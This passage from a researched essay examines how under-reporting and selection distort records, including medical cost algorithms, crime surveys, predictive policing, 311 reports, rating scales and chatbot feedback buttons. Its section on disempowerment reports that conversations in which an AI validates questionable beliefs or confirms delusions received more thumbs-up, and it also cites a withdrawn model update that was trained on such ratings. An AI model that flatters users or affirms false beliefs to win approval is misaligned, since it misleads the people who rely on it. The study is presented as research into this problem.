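| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
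| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly on costs and illness, and a hospital could justify choosing any of the labels. But the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

Doctors made the final decision on most places on the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

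This study covered one hospital, but the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

The measure of health is partly a record of care, since a diagnosis goes on file only after a patient sees a doctor. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, as the diabetes survey described earlier suggests, the true gap is larger than the one the researchers found.

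The data a model receives about a person can also depend on which services that person uses. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova point out in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* that US government agencies routinely hold health records for people on the public insurance programmes Medicaid and Medicare but not for the privately insured. In that data, a person with no recorded illness may be healthy or may simply have private insurance.

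### Crimes that victims do not report

Since the 1970s, the US government has supplemented police records with a survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime, including crimes they did not report to the police. The survey now covers about 240,000 people a year, according to *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026). It excludes murder because it relies on interviews with victims.

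The survey found 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2025). Victims or others reported 11.2 of these to the police, or 48%, but the rate varied widely between crimes. The bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* put it at 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. At these rates, if a city had as many rapes and sexual assaults as robberies, its police would receive about three reports of robbery for every report of rape or sexual assault.

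Surveys have errors too. In 2024 the bureau gave part of its sample a redesigned questionnaire and the rest the old one (Newsroom America, *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey*, 2026). The old questionnaire produced the figure of 23.3. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 28.7 from the new one. Both samples came from the same population in the same year, so most of the 23% difference probably comes from how the questions were asked.

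The change of questionnaire also shows how proxy drift can mislead. The preliminary rate for 2025, from the new questionnaire, is 25.7, down from a comparable figure of 28.7 for 2024, although the fall in total violent crime was too small to rule out chance. Comparing the 2025 rate with the old questionnaire's figure for 2024 would wrongly suggest that violence had risen by 10%. The bureau could make the correct comparison only because it had run both versions for a year.

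### Patrols that create their own records

Police also record crimes that officers come across themselves, and which crimes they find depends on where they are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that compared such records with a second measure. The first, in Seattle, used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs. It found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The second used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after allowing for how fast people drove.

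Predictive policing systems can widen such differences because they use past records to decide where to send officers, and what the officers find there is added to the records used for the next decision. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls that represents the police database. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour determines whether the only officer goes to area A (red) or area B (black). The share of black balls is therefore the chance that the officer will go to area B. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

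Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The paper assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, 52.4% of the new balls will be black on average, which is the right share. But once 52.4% of the balls in the urn are black, the officer visits B more often than A, and 54.8% of the new balls will be black. New records are always more lopsided than the existing ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

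If the two areas have identical crime rates, the patrols settle at a random split whose odds depend on the initial records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. The police could end up sending 80% of their patrols to one area, and their crime records would appear to justify it.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. The researchers ran the model with estimates of daily drug crime in two parts of Oakland, California. Based on those estimates, the area with more crime should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the database contained only crimes that officers discovered, that area ended up with all the patrols. When discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives it about 60%, assuming that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

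The researchers also propose a correction. If the officer spends 90% of the time in A and 10% in B, the police should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Two areas with equal crime would then add equally to the database. In simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the right split in the urn and in a version of PredPol, a commercial system. Police can make this correction because they know how often they visited each area, and therefore how the chance of discovering a crime differed. But it assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate in every area, and the researchers warn that their solutions may fail otherwise.

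### Predicting crime from victims' reports

Companies that sell predictive policing systems have objected that such studies do not describe their products. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the maker of HunchLab said it relied on victims' reports. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) responds to this defence by testing what happens when a system learns only from crimes that victims report.

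The test used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, covering the first half of 2014. Unusually, the survey gives results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims but only 13% of them reported it, so the police would hear from about 23 in every 1,000 residents. In Usme, only 9% were victims but 33% of them reported it, so the police would hear from about 30 in every 1,000. Usme would therefore appear to have more crime than Usaquén, although half as large a share of its residents were victims.

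The researchers simulated six years of crime in Bogotá to match these rates, then deleted crimes at random so that each district kept only the share its residents would report. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Both were the type PredPol uses, in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted chance of another nearby. Every day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime.

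The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of these hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted only 20.4% of the right number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% of victims report. Some squares also needed much more crime than others before the model selected them. On the simulation's reduced scale, the lowest true crime rate among selected squares averaged 0.73 crimes a day in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe and 0.27 in Kennedy. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes in each square, had the same problem.

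To correct for underreporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This gave roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares each have ten crimes and victims in the district report 20% of crimes. By chance, the police may hear about three crimes in one square and one in the other. Dividing by 20% turns these into 15 and 5, which corrects the district's total but doesn't remove the random difference between the squares. To correct each square, the city would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately.

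Even the district rates are uncertain. If the survey spread its 10,000 participants evenly, a typical district would have had about 65 victims, and its reporting rate would have a margin of error of around ten percentage points. This would matter to a police force that used the rates for correction, but it does not undermine the simulation, which treats them as exact to see what they would cause.

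Because the crimes are synthetic, the study shows how reporting rates like Bogotá's would affect such a system, not how any deployed system has behaved. It also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it. A later simulation of policing in Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), applies the same reporting probability to every neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations.

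Police forces also cannot safely guess which neighbourhoods report less crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study of assaults in which the reporting rate was 44% when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. They also note that disadvantaged neighbourhoods do not consistently report less crime. Adjusting for assumed under-reporting in Black or poor neighbourhoods could therefore make the predictions worse.

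### Repeat calls about the same fallen tree

Cities also rely on residents to tell them about potholes, broken hydrants and dangerous trees. New York's 311 service receives more than three million such reports a year, but there is no independent survey of problems such as fallen branches to check them against. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) showed how to estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves, using the fact that several people often report the same problem.

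The method has four steps:

1. Use the first report only as proof that the problem exists. Every problem in the database has at least one report, so counting it would make all residents look like eager reporters.
2. Count further reports of the same problem, from the moment of the first report until the city inspects or repairs it, or until a fixed period has passed. The main analysis used a limit of 100 days.
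3. Add up these further reports for all problems of the same type in the same area, and divide by the total number of days over which the researchers counted them. The result is the reporting rate per day.
4. Divide 1 by this rate to get the average time that such a problem waits for its first report.

For example, if three broken branches had two, one and three further reports over 10, 20 and 30 days respectively, the rate is 6 reports in 60 days, or 0.1 a day. At that rate, a broken branch would go unreported for ten days on average. In practice the researchers used a regression, so each estimate also drew on data from similar problems and neighbouring areas.

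Instead of using a second measure, the method assumes that residents report independently of one another and at a rate that stays the same throughout the life of a problem, including before the first report. People may not bother to call if they see that a neighbour already has. If some problems are harder to notice than others of the same type, those that nobody reports are missing from the data, and the estimated delay will be too short. The city also has to identify duplicates correctly. In New York, the researchers could remove repeat calls by the same person because the parks department gave them anonymised caller details.

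The simplest form of the model did not fit New York's data well, so the researchers added a separate probability that a problem attracts no further reports during the period, whatever its reporting rate. They estimated this probability at 66%. Their estimates of delay leave it out, so the comparisons between areas are more reliable than the estimated number of days.

The New York data contained 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The model estimates that a hazardous tree in poor condition is first reported after an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are harder to see, the estimates are 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. In a comparison of smaller areas, the researchers found that reporting rates for similar problems were three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

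Reporting rates were higher in areas with higher population density, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. The patterns for income, education and race changed little when the researchers controlled for density, so density alone does not explain them. The researchers do not claim that any of these associations between neighbourhoods is causal.

Liu and colleagues also analysed more than 900,000 reports from Chicago. Residents there also reported urgent problems faster, open fire hydrants fastest of all, and reporting rates differed widely between neighbourhoods. Density and the share of Black residents were associated with reporting rates in the same direction as in New York, but some other characteristics were not. A correction based on New York's demographics could therefore be wrong for Chicago.

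Two checks support the method. Its estimates show that people report dangerous problems sooner than minor ones, as expected, and the researchers also tested it on storm damage, which happens at a roughly known time. In New York, neighbourhoods with higher estimated reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded problems per tree, so ranking neighbourhoods' reporting by a simple count of problems would have got the order slightly wrong.

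Delays in reporting add to delays in repair. The most dangerous tree problems typically took up to two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and up to 14 days in Queens. In response to the study, the parks department was considering whether to inspect low-reporting areas on its own initiative and prioritize problems that had probably gone unreported the longest.

The method suits problems that many people can see, but the researchers say it does not easily extend to private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat or a case of food poisoning. A chatbot's answer is usually private too, because only the person who asked for it sees it and no one else can file a duplicate report.

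### What records can show without a second measure

To measure all these reporting gaps, researchers needed something besides a count, whether a blood test, an interview or an assumption about repeat callers. When they have only the records, they can still look for unusual patterns. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*. They divided the city into 1,058 areas and built a profile of each, including the hours and days of its recorded crimes. They then used a model to find areas with similar records, and scored each area by how far its profile differed from those of the areas similar to it.

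The ranking hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of peers, so the method is consistent, but this does not show that it detects under-reporting. An area may stand out because victims there avoid the police, or because its crime, land use or policing is different. The method could also miss widespread under-reporting, because it chooses peers from the same records. Neighbourhoods where people under-report in the same way could be matched with one another, and none would stand out.

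Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues present high scores as a reason to investigate an area, not as direct evidence of under-reporting. A city could use the ranking to decide where to run a victim survey first, but it would need the survey to find out whether people there report less.

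## Experiments on raters: how the scale and the invitation change the rating

A company that collects ratings can change the scale or whom it asks and see how the scores change, whereas researchers who study complaints and crime reports have to work with people's existing reporting habits. Such changes help separate two errors that look the same in an average. Customers may give a lower score than the work deserved, or the customers who give scores may have had different experiences from those who don't.

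Let $Y$ be the score a customer gives, $Y^*$ the score the work deserved, and $R = 1$ if the customer leaves a rating. The error in the published average is then

$$E[Y \mid R=1] - E[Y^*] = \underbrace{E[Y - Y^* \mid R=1]}_{\text{score bias}} + \underbrace{E[Y^* \mid R=1] - E[Y^*]}_{\text{selection}}.$$

Suppose a plumber's jobs deserve 4.5 stars on average. The customers who leave ratings had better jobs, which deserved 4.7 on average, but they give only 4.6. The score bias is −0.1 and the selection error is +0.2, so the published average is 0.1 too high even though those customers rated the work lower than it deserved. The two errors need different remedies. According to *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, collecting more reviews reduces random noise but may make selection bias worse.

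### Stars and thumbs on a home-services platform

The best-known experiment on the scale itself is by Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles, published in *Nature* in 2025. They studied a platform where customers in the United States and Canada hire people for jobs around the home. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the data covered 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 ratings. On a five-star scale, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers got top marks 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*.

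This small gap affected pay because the platform gave workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. About 85% of customers gave five stars, as Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* notes, so four stars counted against a worker even if the customer meant it as praise.

The platform then replaced the stars with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without announcing the change. Under the new system, white workers got a thumbs-up 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%. Among workers who joined after the switch, the researchers found no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

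*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests that a mildly prejudiced customer can take one star off good work and still feel that the rating is positive. With only two options, the same customer would have to rate good work as bad, which few are willing to do.

The gap could also have closed without any change in prejudice. If non-white workers' jobs had been slightly worse on average, some of their ratings would have been fours instead of fives, and both would have become a thumbs-up after the switch. The question may have changed too, since Rotman Insights Hub describes the new version as asking whether customers would use the worker again. And when both groups' percentages are close to 100, they can't differ by much. White workers' odds of a top rating were 1.32 times those of non-white workers before the switch and 1.13 times afterwards, so by this measure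 the gap shrank by more than half but did not disappear completely. The researchers no longer detected a disparity, and the remaining difference may be due to chance.

The researchers addressed the first problem in a series of preregistered online experiments. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, participants rated workers who had performed equally well but differed in race. The researchers also measured what psychologists call modern racism, a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. On the five-star scale, participants who held such beliefs more strongly were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. These beliefs had less influence when participants rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

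In another experiment, the researchers kept the five stars but told some participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Participants with stronger racist beliefs rated non-white workers more favourably than similar participants without that instruction. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this the most interesting discovery. It is also the best evidence that the thumbs scale did more than hide small deductions, because these participants could still take off a star but did so less.

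The experiments covered only male workers, and the researchers ask others to replicate them. They also warn that participants in online studies may guess the purpose and hide their prejudice, and that detecting effects this small may take tens of thousands of ratings.

The new scale loses some information, since a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish adequate from excellent work. The researchers reply that customers rarely made that distinction reliably with stars. For platforms that need more detail, they suggest several specific yes-or-no questions instead of one overall score.

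### Who stays silent until someone asks

Customers rated at most 69% of the jobs on the platform, and changing the scale does not provide information about what the customers who left no rating thought. The opinions of people who don't post reviews are usually unknown, but Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had data on some of them. A large hotel group sent its guests a private satisfaction survey and then invited a random quarter of those who answered to post a public review. Karaman therefore knew how satisfied these guests were whether or not they posted one. The sample contained 389,789 completed surveys from 2014 and 2015.

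Karaman's estimates imply the following chances that a guest would post a review:

| Private rating | Posts without an invitation | Posts after an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 4 out of 10 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without an invitation, the angriest guests were more than twice as likely to post as the happiest and more than six times as likely as those who gave a 7. After an invitation, the angriest and the happiest posted about equally often, and the gap between them and guests in the middle was much smaller. If we counted only the worst and best stays, the complaint ratio $k$ would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.

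The invitations made the spread of public ratings much closer to that of private ones, but they did not correct the average. For a typical hotel, the private ratings averaged 4.41 on a five-point scale. Karaman calculated that the public average would be 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone and 4.49 if it invited no one. Delighted guests far outnumbered angry ones, so being even modestly more likely to post than guests in the middle was enough for them to pull the average up.

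Invitations also changed the scores. Guests who posted on their own initiative saw the hotel's existing average as they wrote, while invited guests did not. Among guests who had privately given 2 out of 10, 96% of those invited posted the equivalent one star, but only 60% of those uninvited did, and the rest posted higher ratings. Part of the difference may be inertia, because the hotel filled in the invited guests' stars from the survey. But Karaman found that uninvited guests changed their ratings more when their own experience was further from the displayed average, which suggests that they were conforming to it.

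This conformity biases scores without any prejudice, and here it partly offset the selection bias. By Karaman's measure, it halved the mismatch between the ratings of uninvited guests and those of all surveyed guests. A hotel that hid the average to get more honest scores, but still relied on volunteers, would have ended up with less representative reviews.

All these guests had already answered a survey that about 98% of recipients ignored. That may explain why so many accepted the invitation, since people who have just agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about guests who never respond to anything.

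Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market*, analysed an Airbnb experiment on 654,868 listings that had no reviews and whose latest guest had not written one, typically for eight or nine days. Airbnb sent a reminder to the guests of a random half of the listings, and sent the other guests a reminder with the offer of a $25 coupon for writing a review. The coupon offer raised the share of guests who wrote one from 24.2% to 37.1% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41.

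The average rating changed little, but the guests who wrote only because of the coupon differed more from the volunteers. If the coupon did not alter what the volunteers wrote, the additional reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. About 49% of them gave five stars, compared with 63% of reviews in the group without coupons, and 11% gave three stars, compared with 6%. One-star reviews made up just under 2% in both cases, so the guests whom the coupon persuaded to write were more often mildly disappointed than very unhappy.

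Even when Airbnb offered the coupon, many of the worst stays went unreviewed, and stays that had led to a complaint to the company were less likely to get a review than other stays. The coupon also appealed more to guests on cheaper, shorter trips. Guests who wrote for a coupon rated too generously, since they had had worse experiences than guests who gave the same star rating without one. Paying people thus reduced the selection bias but added a score bias, and the remaining selection bias and the score bias both made the average too high.

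On TripAdvisor, invitations raised ratings instead of lowering them. Wang (2026), an information systems researcher in Hong Kong, describes a study of more than 500 hotels that examined how ratings changed after hotels began using a TripAdvisor tool to email review invitations to guests. The researchers compared each hotel's TripAdvisor reviews with its reviews on Expedia, which had no such tool. The emails increased the number of reviews by 34.3% and the average rating by 0.151 stars.

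The results may differ because of who sent the invitations. Airbnb chose listings at random and contacted guests itself, whereas the hotels on TripAdvisor had an interest in good ratings, and Karaman cites press reports of hotels that invited only guests they expected to be positive. Timing may also explain the difference, because the guests in the Airbnb experiment had already gone a week without writing a review. A higher response rate is therefore not enough to show a company that its invitations reduce selection, and it also needs to know who received them.

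The TripAdvisor study also found that the number of unsolicited reviews fell by 15.5% after a hotel began to send invitations. Wang reports that people who had started out as volunteers wrote fewer reviews in total, so guests switching to the link in the email would not fully explain the drop. The researchers think that being asked made reviewing feel like a favour to the hotel instead of a service to other travellers. The solicited reviews were also less specific and 16.9% shorter.

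### The same teacher under two names

Ratings of real workers mix prejudice with any real differences in their performance. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence that customers of an American restaurant chain may discriminate against staff by race and gender, but service also varies from one waiter to another. An online course makes it easier to separate prejudice from performance, because students may know their teacher only by name.

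MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2014), in *What's in a Name*, ran an experiment at a university in North Carolina. A man and a woman each taught two discussion groups in a five-week online course, one under their own name and one under the other's. They used the same marking scheme, posted comments at the same times of day and returned work at the same times. Over 90% of the class filled in the evaluation, so who chose to respond could hardly have affected the result.

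Students gave higher ratings when they believed their teacher was a man. Their average rating for promptness was 4.35 out of 5 when they believed the teacher was a man and 3.55 when they believed the teacher was a woman, although both teachers had kept to the same timetable. They also gave significantly higher ratings for fairness and giving praise when they believed the teacher was a man.

However, the analysis included only 43 students, in groups of 8 to 12. Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers*, found that the result depended on three of the students, who gave the lowest possible score on all or nearly all the questions. All three believed their teacher was a woman. Across the 12 questions in the original analysis, the gap between the supposed man and the supposed woman averaged 0.54 points with these three students included and 0.13 without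 them. Even with them, the difference in the overall score was not statistically significant ($p = 0.128$).

Removing the three students does not prove that there was no prejudice. If prejudice leads a few people to give extremely low scores, a researcher who deletes those scores deletes the evidence. But three students who would have been unhappy with any teacher could also have ended up in these groups by luck. There were 20 students in the groups with a supposed woman and 23 in the others, so the chance that all three would do so is

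$$\frac{20}{43} \times \frac{19}{42} \times \frac{18}{41} \approx 9\%.$$

That is too likely to rule out. The experiment also had only one teacher of each sex. Uttl and Violo reanalysed the same data as an earlier team, which had reached the opposite conclusion, so neither paper is a replication. The design is a good way to isolate score bias, but this experiment was too small to measure it.

### The same service and different customers

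People can also judge service by different standards. InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*, an article by researchers about their own study, reports that people from under-represented racial and ethnic groups tend to rate poor customer service less negatively than white people do. The researchers' explanation is that people who often face discrimination do not always notice bad service. Such a comparison separates the raters' standards from differences in service only if both groups judge the same service.

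If the finding is right, a company that compares satisfaction between groups could fail to notice that it treats one group worse. Suppose white customers give a bad visit two stars and other customers give the same visit three. Equal averages would then mean the company was treating its other customers worse.

A two-point scale might not help in this case. It hides a disagreement between four stars and five, but if one group considers a mediocre visit just good enough and the other just too poor, the first will click thumbs-up and the second thumbs-down. A small difference in standards then produces the largest difference the scale can record.

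### Applying the results to chatbot answers

None of these experiments involved chatbots, which already commonly use thumbs buttons. If the explanation by Botelho and colleagues also applies to chatbots, users who find a useful answer slightly irritating, perhaps because of its dialect or tone, will still tend to give it a thumbs-up. Their experiments varied the race of a worker, so testing this would require a new experiment that varies the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

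Switching to thumbs does not correct for selection. In the earlier example of two groups of chatbot users, approval was 44% in one and 80% in the other, although the answers were equally good and every thumb was honest. Selection was probably not a large problem on the home-services platform, since the racial gap disappeared after the switch. That may be because its customers rated most jobs, whereas chatbot users leave most answers unrated.

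Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but side-by-side comparisons could bring it back. When both answers are good, a user who has to choose one cannot record that both are acceptable, so a slight dislike of one answer's style can decide the choice. A reward model is then trained on that choice as evidence of quality. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same pairs of answers, ask some to choose one and others to rate each answer thumbs up or down, and compare how much an irrelevant feature affected the two sets of ratings.

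Asking a random sample of users for ratings would probably bring in more people with middling opinions, as it did at the hotels. Karaman's results suggest that the average could still be wrong, and the Airbnb experiment suggests that paying users might make them more lenient. The size and even the direction of these effects may differ for chatbots, because a guest who has met the host has reasons to be polite or stay silent that a chatbot user lacks.

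## Feedback logs from chatbots: who reacts, to what, and what a reaction means

Chatbot users leave ratings far less often than the home-services customers did. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations with about 36,000 turns, and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6% of turns. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least about two-thirds of the users rated nothing.

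Users show dissatisfaction much more often in other ways. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, counted six possible signs of it in 40,000 chat sessions:

| What the user did | Times |
|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the request | 4,773 |
| Moved on too quickly to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complained in words | 199 |
| Dismissed the answer | 187 |
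| Clicked "dislike" | 65 |

Users repeated or rephrased requests more than 200 times for every dislike. Some of these repeats probably did not indicate a failure, because the researchers identified them by their similarity to the user's previous message, and a person who asks about the weather in Paris and then in Rome also sends two similar messages. But even if nine-tenths were false alarms, more than 20 would remain for every dislike.

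Praise is rare too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and suggests that satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. Users who give up also end the conversation, and the two cases look the same in the log, so none of these figures gives the complaint ratio $k$.

### Who clicks

Little is known about the chatbot users who give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that the number and characteristics of ChatGPT users who submit feedback are not freely available. A later OpenAI study of ChatGPT gives the ages and likely genders of users in general, but not of those who rate answers.

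Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. More than half of those who used the thumbs reported doing so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are much too high for users in general, because the researchers sought people who had given feedback. They recruited on AI forums and social media, and screened paid participants with a question about giving feedback. Respondents may also have overestimated how often they clicked, although someone who rates one answer in each long session could truthfully report using the thumbs every time they use ChatGPT.

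Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Commenting also varied by region. Otherwise, the types of feedback varied little across demographic groups. All the associations were weak or moderate, and differences between smaller groups could easily go undetected in a sample that was 63% male and mostly under 35.

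If the pattern for daily users holds more widely, feedback logs overrepresent them, both because they receive more answers that they could rate and because they are more likely to rate any at all. Among the 78 respondents who had not used any of the three feedback features, the most common reason was that they didn't know about them.

### What people think the buttons are for

Whether users click a thumbs-down also depends on the type of problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports an interface study in which participants considered scenarios where an AI feature had gone wrong. They readily chose the thumbs when the answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When they thought the problem was technical or potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it. This was especially likely if they took the thumbs for a simple vote and did not realise that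 a click would open a form for details.

Thumbs-down counts could make serious failures look rarer than they are if users report them less often than minor ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 irrelevant answers and 100 dangerous ones, and users click thumbs-down on 5% of the irrelevant answers but only 1% of the dangerous ones. The developer receives 50 clicks about irrelevance and one about danger, so dangerous answers make up about 9% of the failures but only about 2% of the thumbs-down. These rates are invented, but they show the risk of assuming that people always report the worst failures most readily. Some products also have a separate route for legal complaints, and a developer who counts only thumbs will miss those complaints.

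Most of the alternatives the researchers tested were less popular. Some participants could not tell how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down, and a five-star scale seemed unclear and needlessly detailed.

Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey supports this. People who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the system or report a bug. Apart from miscellaneous replies, social and ethical concerns were the least common motive, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT.

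Users who leave negative comments may still be satisfied. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments with satisfaction scores in two surveys of software users. Positive comments were a good sign of high satisfaction, but negative comments were a poor sign of low satisfaction, because many people who gave high scores also wrote about something they disliked. The researchers attribute this to users mentioning problems in the hope that somebody will fix them.

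### When users approve of conversations that may harm them

A thumbs-up can also be misleading if users like an answer that is bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They consider a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for it, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

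| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user regularly leaves some significant decisions to the AI | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI |

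A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one classified the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because the later analysis separates moderate from mild and a one-level error can put a conversation in the wrong group.

Severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common type, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of them. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

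The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so the mix of topics does not explain it.

Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had happened. Among these, the share of thumbs-up was still above the baseline when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had apparently acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. People may mark a conversation down only once they notice the harm. However, the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify the second group, so the low ratings partly follow from how the researchers defined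 that group.

Sharma and colleagues caution that users chose which conversations to rate, that each rating covered the whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. Because users chose what to rate, $k$ may differ between conversations with and without disempowerment potential. In the earlier example, 80% satisfaction and a $k$ of 5 gave 44% approval. If $k$ were only 3 for conversations with disempowerment potential, the same satisfaction would give 57% approval. A lower $k$ is plausible if people who confide in a chatbot are reluctant to mark it down. Many of these conversations also ran to dozens of exchanges, and users who dislike the chatbot's manner may leave before then.

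The study therefore shows a gap between approval and likely benefit only among users who gave ratings. The gap could be smaller, larger or absent among all users. Even if every user had given a rating, the ratings would measure only how people felt at the time, and the researchers could not follow them afterwards to see how things turned out.

The gap among raters still matters to a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for its withdrawn GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues also checked whether one of Anthropic's reward models had a similar bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. If the reward model strongly favoured disempowering answers, their share would have risen as the sets grew,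 but it barely changed. The model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the preference that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did little to discourage disempowering answers either.

### Automatic scores for satisfaction

Because so few users click feedback buttons, OpenAI also infers satisfaction from what people write next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI and academic economists. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. GPT-5 then read the surrounding conversation, including the next two messages, and classified the interaction as good, bad or unknown based on whether the user then expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

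Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by mid-2025. The ratio varied widely by topic: 1.7 for multimedia (including making images), 2.7 for technical help, and more than 7 for self-expression (including small talk, role play and conversations about relationships). Messages that asked for information or advice scored better than those that asked ChatGPT to produce something.

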